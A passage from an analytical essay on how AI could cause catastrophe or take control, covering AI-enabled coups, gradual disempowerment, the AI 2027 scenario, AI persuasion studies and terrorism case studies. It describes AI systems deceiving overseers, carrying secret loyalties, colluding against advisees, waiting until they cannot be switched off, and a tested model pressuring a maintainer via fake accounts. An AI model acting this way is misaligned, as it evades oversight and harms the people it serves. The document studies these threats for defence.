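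People also have to decide what to do before either side can prove anything. With medicines and nuclear reactors, governments usually make the developer show that the product is safe, because the developer chooses to create the risk and knows most about it. A 1% chance of extinction would mean about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, so someone could support a halt to AI development while thinking the pessimists are probably wrong. But delaying useful AI could also lead to deaths, and a government that demanded proof that no route to catastrophe existed would never allow anything. Governments have to decide how much evidence is enough, as they do with medicines, although medicines can first be tested on a few thousand people.

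Several kinds of evidence would support the pessimists:

- AI repeatedly finds methods in biology or engineering that experts had failed to list when someone asked them in advance.
- It finds them with few experiments.
- The new methods avoid the materials and facilities that defenders guard.
- In realistic exercises, attackers with better AI but fewer resources beat defenders who have AI too.

Optimists would gain support if new methods kept needing the same scarce inputs as old ones, or if scientists could give physical reasons why any method must. It would also help if increasingly capable AI systems searched for gaps in the list and found none, although an AI with hostile goals might find a gap and not report it. Searches by outsiders should count for more than searches by the people who wrote the list, since anyone can design a defence that they can't break themselves.

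### From mathematics and software to the physical world

In the book's story, the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, when it finishes training. An AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026, so that level of mathematical ability is no longer fictional. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and in December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two models had broken into a hardened practice network with no planted weaknesses.

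These results are strong evidence for the argument's first premise. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and their failure turned out to be a poor guide to what a different kind of searcher could find. The results are much weaker evidence that an AI could find and carry out an unlisted route in the physical world. A computer can check a proof, and a program that breaks into another program either works or doesn't. An AI can make thousands of bad attempts at either in private, using little time or material. A bad attempt to make a new material or organism uses supplies and time, and somebody may notice it.

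A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each idea an attacker tries has a 2% chance of working, and each failure has some chance of exposing the attacker. The attacker keeps trying until an idea works or a failure exposes it.

| Chance that a failure gives the attacker away | Chance of success before discovery |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100%, given enough attempts |
| 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% |
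| 50% | 4% |

The first row roughly describes an AI working on a proof. An AI in a closely monitored laboratory might be more like the last two. Better planning would help in both cases by raising the 2% chance that an idea works. If half the ideas worked, the attacker would succeed about 91% of the time, even with a 10% risk of discovery after each failure. An AI's chances therefore depend heavily on how much it can learn from theory, simulations and published data before it has to run physical experiments. In the LabBench tests, even the best agents of 2026 were poor at choosing a laboratory's next step, but the models are improving quickly.

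Better surveillance of laboratories would not help against every route. An AI could use software skills to take control of physical equipment that people had already built and tested, which would let it avoid most of the slow experiments. It could also try to persuade people to act for it, and it can practise this in ordinary conversations, where a failed attempt may just look like a bad answer.

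## Gaining power through human institutions

Defenders can look for the materials an attacker would need to build a weapon, but a takeover might not require a new weapon. Institutions already have money, armies and millions of people who follow orders, so anyone who gains control of a defence ministry also gains its budget, forces and staff.

### The surrender of the Netherlands

The Existential Risk Observatory argued that RAND's study of extinction had set the bar too high, citing the Dutch surrender in 1940. On 14 May, German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. The Netherlands then surrendered. The Observatory concluded that taking control of a population requires far fewer deaths than exterminating it, because an attacker only has to convince people that resistance is pointless.

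But the figure leaves out most of the force involved. Germany had invaded four days earlier, its troops were already in part of Rotterdam, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the fighting. Germany was also threatening to bomb Utrecht next. In the Blitz of 1940–41, German bombs killed about 43,000 people in Britain, or 0.09% of the population. That was about seven times the Dutch share, yet Britain didn't surrender, largely because the German army couldn't cross the Channel. An AI that could kill 1,150 people but had no army would be in a much weaker position than Germany was against either country.

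The occupation that followed is a better example for the Observatory's purposes. The senior civil servants who ran the Dutch ministries mostly stayed in their posts, as did the police, so a fairly small German administration could govern the country through Dutch institutions. The Dutch regained their country because outside armies defeated Germany. If a takeover covered the whole world, there would be no outside army to reverse it.

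An AI, or a group using one, would still need a substitute for the invading army. At least three accounts describe how it could gain power without an army.

### A small group that seizes a state

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a country, including an established democracy. In an interview about the paper, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, begins with how people stage coups without AI. Plotters have always needed a lot of cooperation. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin for the politician Wolfgang Kapp, and the German government fled. But civil servants wouldn't carry out Kapp's orders, workers across the country went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days.

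AI could reduce the need for cooperation in several ways. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to them, then sell those systems to the army. The systems would pass the usual security tests and behave normally until the coup. Or a few people could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build their power until they were strong enough to act.

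A made-up example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose each person the plotters need has a 2% chance of exposing them. If they need 200 people, the chance that nobody exposes them is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If AI does most of the work and they need only ten people, the chance is about 82%.

Copies of one AI model are likely to behave alike, so an army of them might all refuse an illegal order that would split human soldiers. A well-designed AI army could therefore be harder to use for a coup than a human one, but a badly designed one would have no dissenters. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against this kind of misuse and to check their models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's models can't compromise every system.

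People who use AI to seize a state might not keep power. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that they have to trust the AI and can't easily have other humans keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would make it much easier for the AI to take over. Defenders who worry only about dictators may therefore want many of the same precautions as those who worry only about misaligned AI.

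### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people. A company needs workers, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate people and to avoid making them too angry.

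AI could remove those reasons one at a time:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. People then stop learning skills that AI is about to take over, so companies have even more reason to replace them.
2. Wages shrink, and so does what people can buy. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, about 60% of US output had gone to pay for labour for over a century, and household spending was around 70% of output. As those shares fall, companies have less reason to make what people want.
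3. Governments raise more of their taxes from AI businesses and less from citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live off oil and can afford to ignore their people.
4. Police forces and armies use machines, which don't refuse orders because they sympathise with a crowd.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. A company that profits from automation can spend some of the profit lobbying against limits on automation. If the government instead taxes AI to support people who have lost their jobs, they will have enough to live on, but they will rely on a government that no longer depends on them.

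In the milder outcome, people are comfortable and well entertained but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over control in a way that leads to its extinction. This is one researcher's judgement, but it shows that some people consider this route at least as dangerous as a sudden attack.

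There are good objections. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway has a lot of oil money and has remained a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil. So democratic habits may last for some time after governments stop needing taxpayers. However, both examples come from countries where humans still staff the police, the courts and the army, so we can't infer from them what would happen if that changed too.

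*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, common to several scenarios of this kind, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism seems fair for scenarios in which institutions also break down, because chip factories and data centres need working supply chains and a government that enforces contracts. A serious enough breakdown might stop the AI progress that was causing it. But the objection applies much less to scenarios in which the economy thrives while people lose their place in it.

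Another possible defence is for people to own the AI businesses and live off the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats stayed fairly rich, though, and many people would find that acceptable as a worst outcome.

### Authority that people hand over

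*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI gains power mainly by being good at its job. Kaveh criticised the ending, in which the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. By then the AI has been in charge for about two years, and it took power without a coup.

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has evidence that one of its models is working against it. The evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. The model's successor, Agent-5, then advises the committee, and later members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. It gives better advice than any human, and people with access talk to it for hours every day. It trades favours between politicians and plays down arguments against its interests. According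 to the story's summary of this ending, the government spreads the AI through the military and among policymakers to make better decisions.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but it doesn't try because people probably could still switch it off. In 2028 it tells the American military that China's AI is designing terrifying new weapons. The generals reluctantly let it run American forces without human approval, while the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. By the end of the year, factories managed by Agent-5 are producing a million robots a month, and it is too late to stop the AI. People probably had their last real chance to keep control in December 2027, when the economy was booming and the AI seemed to be a reliable adviser.

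Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything, since they aren't sure that even a superintelligence would have it. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. This makes the political part of the scenario more believable than if it depended on unlimited persuasion. But it still depends on nearly every important official following the same adviser, and on the few who are suspicious failing to convince anyone.

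AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a later scenario by the same team, written because several companies were close to the lead by early 2026. In it, OpenBrain has two competitors only a month behind. Officials with three AI advisers could compare their advice and more easily spot a slanted recommendation. But this helps only if the AIs don't cooperate against the people they advise, as the American and Chinese AIs eventually do in the original scenario.

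### What a defender could watch

The three accounts involve events and trends that someone could notice, even though none of them requires uranium or a dangerous pathogen at the stage where people lose control.

| What to watch | Coup by a small group | Gradual loss of influence | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command of armed forces | One person can direct or retrain AI-run units without anyone else's approval | Machines replace most soldiers and police | Commanders stop questioning the AI's recommendations |
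| Appointments | A leader dismisses the inspectors, judges and generals who might object | Governments stop filling posts with people | Officials who distrust the AI lose influence |
| Large payments | Money goes to weapons or data centres that no legislature approved | AI systems decide more of what companies buy | Big contracts follow the AI's advice |
| Computing power | Insiders run large jobs that they can't explain | AI businesses use a growing share of energy | The AI manages its own developer's chips |
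| Legal authority | A leader claims emergency powers | Laws become too complicated for people to follow | New rules let the AI act without approval |

The signs of a coup are the most useful, because each is an event a court or legislature could respond to, and many countries already have rules about most of them. But the defenders may work for the person they suspect. A president can often dismiss generals lawfully, and may have a say in who investigates the dismissals.

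Gradual loss of influence has no such events. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, but they list finding the point of no return as an open research question. Some familiar statistics could even look reassuring while people are losing influence. In a simplified model they reproduce, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

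"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue, but it expects these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind countries that don't. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to keep humans from gradually losing power.

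When an institution delegates authority to an AI, the warning signs look like success. Suppose an official notices that a ministry has accepted the AI's last 500 recommendations. This might mean nobody is checking them any more, or that all 500 were good. One way to find out would be to have people decide a random sample of the cases without seeing the AI's answers. That would take time, and it would work only while people could still recognise a good decision.

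### Whether somebody still has to enforce it

People who trust in chokepoints can reply that institutional power ultimately depends on physical force. A bank balance is useful only if banks and courts honour it, and courts rely on the police. If an AI controlled every ministry but no soldiers, people could still send engineers to turn it off.

The attempted coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991 supports this reply. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in Moscow. But the forces they were counting on didn't storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup failed after three days. If every institutional route to takeover eventually needs human soldiers and police to cooperate, defenders can guard against all of these routes at that one stage.

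*AI 2027* partly fits this view, since Agent-5 waits until people can no longer switch it off. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) similarly says that AIs control resources directly only once enough military power is on their side to stop anyone from taking those resources back.

The counter-reply is that the people enforcing the orders may think they are lawful. In 1906 a shoemaker called Wilhelm Voigt put on a second-hand captain's uniform near Berlin and told some passing soldiers to follow him. They helped him arrest the mayor of Köpenick and take the town's cash. The soldiers could have stopped him at any time, but they believed he was a real captain.

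The police caught Voigt ten days later, which suggests an AI that forged an order would have to do something irreversible before anyone checked with the supposed sender. But if a minister has signed the order because an AI recommended it, checking won't help. The soldiers in Moscow knew that people they respected considered the coup illegal. In *AI 2027*, nobody in authority objects, so a soldier who wanted to resist would be breaking the law.

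An AI that depended on human soldiers would not have completed a takeover while they could still change their minds, because people could still remove it. It would have to replace the soldiers with machines or keep their support indefinitely. Replacing an army is expensive and hard to hide, and a government could refuse to do it. But a government may agree if it thinks its rivals are automating their forces, which is the argument Agent-5 uses to persuade the generals. Keeping the support of the soldiers and their commanders would require a great deal of persuasion but no new equipment.

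### How persuasive AI is

Researchers have measured AI persuasion in several large experiments since 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models less accurate.

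The hardest test so far compared AI with experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters among them included four world champions, who helped choose the topics and prepared for weeks.

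| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So the AI didn't need a superhuman understanding of people, but its advantage would still matter wherever nobody limits how much it can write.

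When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Someone who needed an army to stay convinced for years couldn't rely on one conversation. An adviser that people talk to every day could keep renewing the effect, although none of these experiments tested this.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures,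 and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. This suggests an AI seeking helpers might do better to look for people who already agree with it than to convert opponents.

The AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the last experiment of the debaters' study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. But when people made a new decision about donating about four and a half months later, the AI had no detectable effect.

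People who ask an AI for advice may be easier to influence than people who know they are in a debate. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose one of five books, and 61% chose the sponsored book when the AI tried to persuade them in conversation, compared with 22% in the baseline condition. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations with an AI shifted opinions even when the AI had not been instructed to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little education about AI gives people some protection, so there may be simple ways to reduce such effects.

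These studies are good evidence that AI can outperform skilled people at ordinary persuasion, but weak evidence about whether an AI could get a general to join a coup. The participants were mostly paid volunteers, they gave up very little by acting, and nobody they trusted was arguing the other side. A real official has colleagues, lawyers and a career to think about. The AI also has to reach the official, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks to become stricter as AI improves. These limits matter much less for delegated authority, because there the officials seek the AI's advice themselves.

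AI has also pressured people outside such studies. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model being tested had made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

### Permissions as chokepoints

Some lists of AI risks already include these routes, but only as broad categories. People have studied coups for centuries, and Critch and Russell's 2023 list of AI harms includes a gradual handover of control. RAND left these routes out because it was studying extinction, which a takeover need not involve. A category such as "an AI gains authority by giving good advice" could describe thousands of plans in hundreds of institutions, and nobody has written down more than a few of them.

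Routes to power through human institutions can still have chokepoints, because a chokepoint can be a permission as well as a material. The authority to command armed forces is probably the best candidate. If humans who can refuse an order had to carry out any use of force, that would hinder many coups and Agent-5's plan in 2028, including versions nobody has thought of.

A permission is much harder to guard than uranium, though. An official can create one with a signature, and the same signature can cover a million copies of an AI. Inspectors can't detect a loss by weighing what is left, as they can with uranium. The people responsible for guarding permissions often have the strongest reasons to give them away, since an AI that doesn't have to wait for approval wins more battles and finishes more work.

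Human control of force would help least against gradual disempowerment. People could still revolt, which Kulveit and colleagues count among the last checks on a government. But a country could keep all its human soldiers while its citizens lost their jobs, their importance as taxpayers and most of their say in what the economy produced, without the soldiers ever receiving an order they had reason to refuse.

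## What terrorism shows about foreseeing new methods

No superintelligence has ever searched for a way past human defences, so evidence about unlisted routes to AI catastrophe has to come from other cases. Terrorism is probably the best-documented case of intelligent attackers facing defenders who work from lists of known threats. Researchers have catalogued well over 100,000 attacks, and official investigators have reconstructed what defenders had imagined before the deadliest of them.

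### Who had thought of using aircraft as weapons

On September 11, 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners in the United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field. Nearly 3,000 people died. Martha Crenshaw, a political scientist who has written about terrorism since the 1970s, told CTC Sentinel (2026) that specialists had spent that summer expecting al-Qaeda to do something, but that the attack still surprised everyone.

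But the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) lists several people who had already described the method or something close to it.

| Date | Who raised it | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1995 | A captured plotter in the Philippines | Flying a plane into CIA headquarters |
| August 1998 | An intelligence report about a group of Libyans | Crashing a plane into the World Trade Center |
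| September 1998 | An informant at a US consulate in East Asia | Flying a plane full of explosives into an American city |
| 1998 | Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, in an exercise | Terrorists flying a stolen jet full of explosives towards Washington |
| August 1999 | Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A "suicide hijacking operation" by Osama bin Laden's followers |
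| Before the attacks | Planners at NORAD, which guards North American airspace | A hijacked airliner from overseas crashing into the Pentagon |

None of this changed the defences. Nobody could corroborate the two intelligence reports from 1998. At Clarke's exercise, Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to tell them what they were allowed to do, and they had no procedure for asking. The exercise ended without a solution. NORAD's planners dropped the Pentagon scenario because it seemed unrealistic and would have distracted from the main exercise, which was about a war in Korea.

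The FAA's analysts came closest. They had suicide hijacking on their list but rejected it as "an option of last resort", because they assumed bin Laden's followers would hijack a plane to bargain for imprisoned extremists, which they couldn't do if they died in the attack. A government commission on aviation security, set up in 1996 under Vice President Al Gore, consulted experts widely but was mostly worried about bombs and didn't mention suicide hijacking.

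Analysts also had far too many warnings to read. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings. Suppose ten of 50,000 warnings described the right method. An analyst who had time to investigate 100 warnings, chosen at random, would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the ten.

### What the Commission meant by a failure of imagination

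The 9/11 Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Its complaint about imagination was that government agencies had no routine for turning what somebody had imagined into something they could act on, though people often take it to mean that nobody had thought of the attack.

American intelligence agencies did have such a routine for other enemies. After Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, they had spent decades developing ways to anticipate the next one, which came down to four steps:

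1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Work out what signs would give away the most dangerous plans.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous plans, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

The Commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". Agencies had applied them to al-Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the Commission found no evidence that they regularly applied them to anything else al-Qaeda might do.

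If analysts had gone through the steps needed for an attack using aircraft, the Commission thinks they would soon have noticed that the attackers needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Terrorists had never had such a person. The need for one was close to a chokepoint for the plan, and flight schools would have been an obvious place to watch. In July 2001 an FBI report mentioned possible terrorists training in Arizona. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and the head of the CIA received a briefing on the case titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on the warnings because nobody had worked out why it would matter.

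Officials had also failed to imagine how large an attack could be. Before September 11, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. A week before the attacks, Clarke wrote an angry memo asking colleagues to picture the day after a strike, but even he wrote of hundreds of deaths, not thousands.

So September 11 is a better example of a route that several people had thought of but nobody had acted on than of one that nobody had thought of. A team that invents new scenarios can help find routes nobody has thought of, but before September 11 it would only have added to Clarke's warnings. Similarly, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for an attack like the one on October 7, 2023 more than a year before it happened, but officials judged that Hamas wasn't capable of carrying it out.

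The Commission also lists defences that would have made sense even if nobody knew the plan. One was to strengthen cockpit doors, which would hinder any hijacker who wanted the controls, whether to bargain or to crash the plane. Airlines did this after 2001, but the stronger doors made it easier for a pilot to crash a plane on purpose, which was already a known danger. In 2015 a suicidal Germanwings co-pilot used the door to lock the captain out and crashed the plane, killing 150 people.

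### How rarely attackers invent anything

Tin, Margus and Ciottone (2021), in *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks*, counted the weapons used in the 168,003 attacks that the Global Terrorism Database lists from 1970 through 2019. The database leaves out attacks by states. Attackers used explosives in 49% of the attacks and firearms in 27%. They used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 0.2%, or roughly 340 attacks.

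The average attack killed about two people and injured about three. Chemical attacks injured about 50 people on average and biological attacks about 29. These higher averages suggest that these rare weapons are worth worrying about, although with so few cases, one or two very large attacks can account for much of an average.

Counting weapons can also hide new plans, since a database sorted by weapon puts a bomb in a market and a bomb in a president's bathroom in the same category. In *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns* (2006), terrorism researcher Adam Dolnik examined the methods used in 50 years of attacks. He found very few attacks that were creative in any way, even though he counted improvements to a group's existing methods as innovation. Some were unusual, as when Venezuelan militants with submachine guns took paintings by Cézanne and Van Gogh hostage in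 1963. But groups mostly got better at using the same few tactics, and the method that spread fastest was suicide bombing, which is technologically crude. In *Terrorist Innovation* (2016), Dolnik still held that the technologies terrorists use are never completely new.

Researchers disagree about what makes a group try a new method. In 2010 the US Defense Department sponsored a workshop on seven innovative attacks or campaigns, from the Palestinian hijackings that began in 1968 to the London bombings of 2005. Rasmussen and Hafez (2010), in *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, report that the experts mostly saw innovation as a group's way around an obstacle, such as better security or a failed political strategy. Money and leaders who were open to new ideas also mattered.

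Dolnik compared four groups on ten possible causes of innovation and found that the best predictor was a less rational one, a fascination with a particular weapon or technology. Groups without this fascination tended to respond to an obstacle by choosing other targets or attacking more fiercely. Crenshaw told CTC Sentinel that she is still puzzled by why terrorists adopt new methods. They may use whatever technology becomes available, switch methods when governments block the old ones, or choose methods that suit their ideology. There is little evidence for any of these explanations. The workshop studied only a few cases, chosen largely because innovation had occurred, and its experts wanted more research on innovations that failed or that nobody copied.

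Rasmussen and Hafez were pessimistic about predicting the next new method of terrorism. In five of the seven cases they studied, better police or intelligence work could have produced a warning, but the clues made sense only afterwards. They explain that new methods usually combine old ones, and that the possible combinations seem endless. Al-Qaeda, for example, combined hijacking with suicide bombing.

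Whether the combinations are endless depends on how finely one describes them. Dolnik sorts terrorist tactics into nine kinds, including hostage-taking and suicide bombing. Nine kinds form only 36 pairs, which a small team could discuss in a week. September 11 was roughly one of those pairs, hostage-taking plus suicide bombing. But that description includes neither airliners nor pilots, so the team would still have had to do the hard part of getting from a broad category to a concrete plan.

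### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, was much less conservative. Dolnik puts its assets at about $1 billion and says it had some 26 university-trained chemists and microbiologists. It spent millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. It then tried to bring about the apocalypse Asahara had been predicting.

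Some of its ideas were close to science fiction. Members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. But the cult also worked seriously on biological weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes these efforts, drawing on interviews with members by a team led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. In 1990 the cult sprayed liquid that it believed contained botulinum toxin near Japan's parliament, two American naval bases and other targets. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and a member who had nearly drowned in a tank of the liquid showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult tried to spread anthrax from the roof of its building in a residential area. Neighbours complained about the smell, but apparently no one was hurt, because the cult had a harmless strain used in vaccines.

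Bleek thinks the cult had so many problems that fixing any one of them would not have been enough. The man in charge had trained as a virologist and lacked practical experience with bacteria. The cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Its equipment was crude, and it was impatient with technical difficulties. At the launch of his team's study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

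The cult did kill people with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. An attack in Matsumoto in June 1994 killed seven people, and one on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995 killed 12 and injured more than 1,000. The cult had built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but shut it after an accident in the summer of 1994. It rushed the Tokyo attack because it expected the police to raid its buildings. Dolnik contrasts this with a 2003 fire on the Seoul subway, in which a disturbed man killed 192 people with about $3 worth of petrol.

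Aum had more money and scientists than almost any other terrorist group, yet its biological programme harmed nobody, mostly because the cult was incompetent. This is reasonable evidence that lack of skill is a strong barrier, but defenders can't rely on incompetence next time. The police took samples after neighbours complained in 1993, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Aum could therefore fail repeatedly for years without being detected, which gives a persistent attacker the best chance of eventually succeeding.

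The cult chose not to order its bacteria from the collections that supply laboratories, probably because it feared that the police could trace the order. It used worse sources instead, and these are the most likely reason it failed. The risk of being traced may therefore have worked as a defence without anyone noticing, which is some evidence for guarding chokepoints, even ones that a determined group can get around.

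An AI adviser might have recognised some of the cult's mistakes, since several came from ignorance. It could have done less about the cult's impatience, or about Asahara, who eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### What happened when airports got metal detectors

In *substitution*, an attacker switches to another target or method after defenders make the first one harder to exploit. The classic example begins in 1973, when American airports started screening passengers with metal detectors. Dolnik reports that hijacking attempts in the United States fell from 31 to three in the first year.

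Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what the terrorists did instead, using quarterly counts of each kind of international attack from 1968 to 1988. They estimated how these counts changed when a new policy began, with a statistical model in which the number of attacks of each kind could depend on earlier numbers of the others.

| Policy | What fell | What rose |
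|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings, attacks on diplomats | Kidnappings, sieges with hostages, assassinations |
| Stronger embassy buildings | Sieges with hostages | Assassinations |

A third policy was President Reagan's tougher line on terrorism, which included new laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986. It had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

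The economist Walter Enders found that other complicated attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings roughly one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. The detectors could still have reduced the number of people in danger. If 30 kidnappings of one person each replaced 30 hijackings that would each have endangered 100 people, the same number of attacks would endanger 30 people instead of 3,000.

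Dolnik doubts that individual groups switched from hijacking planes to blowing them up as neatly as the totals suggest. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, which hijacked more planes than any other political group, never switched to bombing them in flight. It tried to get past the checkpoints, and groups working with it attacked passengers inside airports. The groups that bombed the most airliners had never hijacked any. At least 46 bombings of planes in flight had already taken place in the 25 years before the detectors arrived. Some of what looks like one attacker changing methods may be one group declining while another grows.

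A review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism method. It did report that metal detectors reduce hijackings, and that some attackers may have switched to other kinds of violence.

The attackers turned to kidnapping and assassination, old methods that defenders already knew about, so a list of known methods would have included them. Enders and Sandler could hardly have discovered a new method, because their data came sorted into established types. But if blocking one method had regularly driven terrorists to invent new ones, Dolnik's case-by-case review should have found more examples.

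Security officials also shifted their attention after a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, and came to think of hijacking as a past threat. In 2001 American rules still let passengers carry knives with blades of up to four inches. Al-Qaeda used a method that had been on the list for decades but that people had stopped taking seriously.

### Exploding pagers and drones in lorries

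States carried out two attacks in 2024 and 2025 that surprised their victims at least as much as September 11 surprised American officials.

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously. Hezbollah walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people and injured about 3,000, including bystanders. Israel had arranged for explosives to be put in the devices before Hezbollah bought them. Hezbollah relied on pagers partly because it feared that Israel could track its mobile phones, so its precaution against tracking exposed it to this attack.

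People had foreseen parts of this. Israel had killed a Hamas bomb-maker with a booby-trapped phone in 1996, and security specialists had warned for years that someone could tamper with equipment before it reached the buyer. But it seems nobody had publicly warned that a state might do this to thousands of an organisation's devices at once.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched more than 100 small drones at Russian air bases from lorries sent deep into Russia. One of the bases was over 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought the number was closer to 20, with about ten destroyed. Here too the elements were familiar. Militants in Syria had attacked a Russian air base with homemade drones in 2018, and Dolnik's 2006 study already mentioned groups in Kashmir experimenting with remote-controlled planes. Distance had protected the bases from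 small drones until Ukraine used lorries to bring the drones within range.

In both cases an expert could have named the general danger beforehand, and the victims still had no defence against the particular plan.

### Would an AI be as conservative?

Terrorists have good reasons to stick to guns and bombs, which are easy to get and usually work. Developing an unfamiliar weapon costs money, may kill the people who make it, and may fail. Using one can also drive away supporters and provoke a government into destroying the group. A human group helped by an AI would still face most of these problems. An AI acting on its own has no supporters to lose and can't catch a disease. It could run many copies of itself, and it might know far more than Aum's scientists did.

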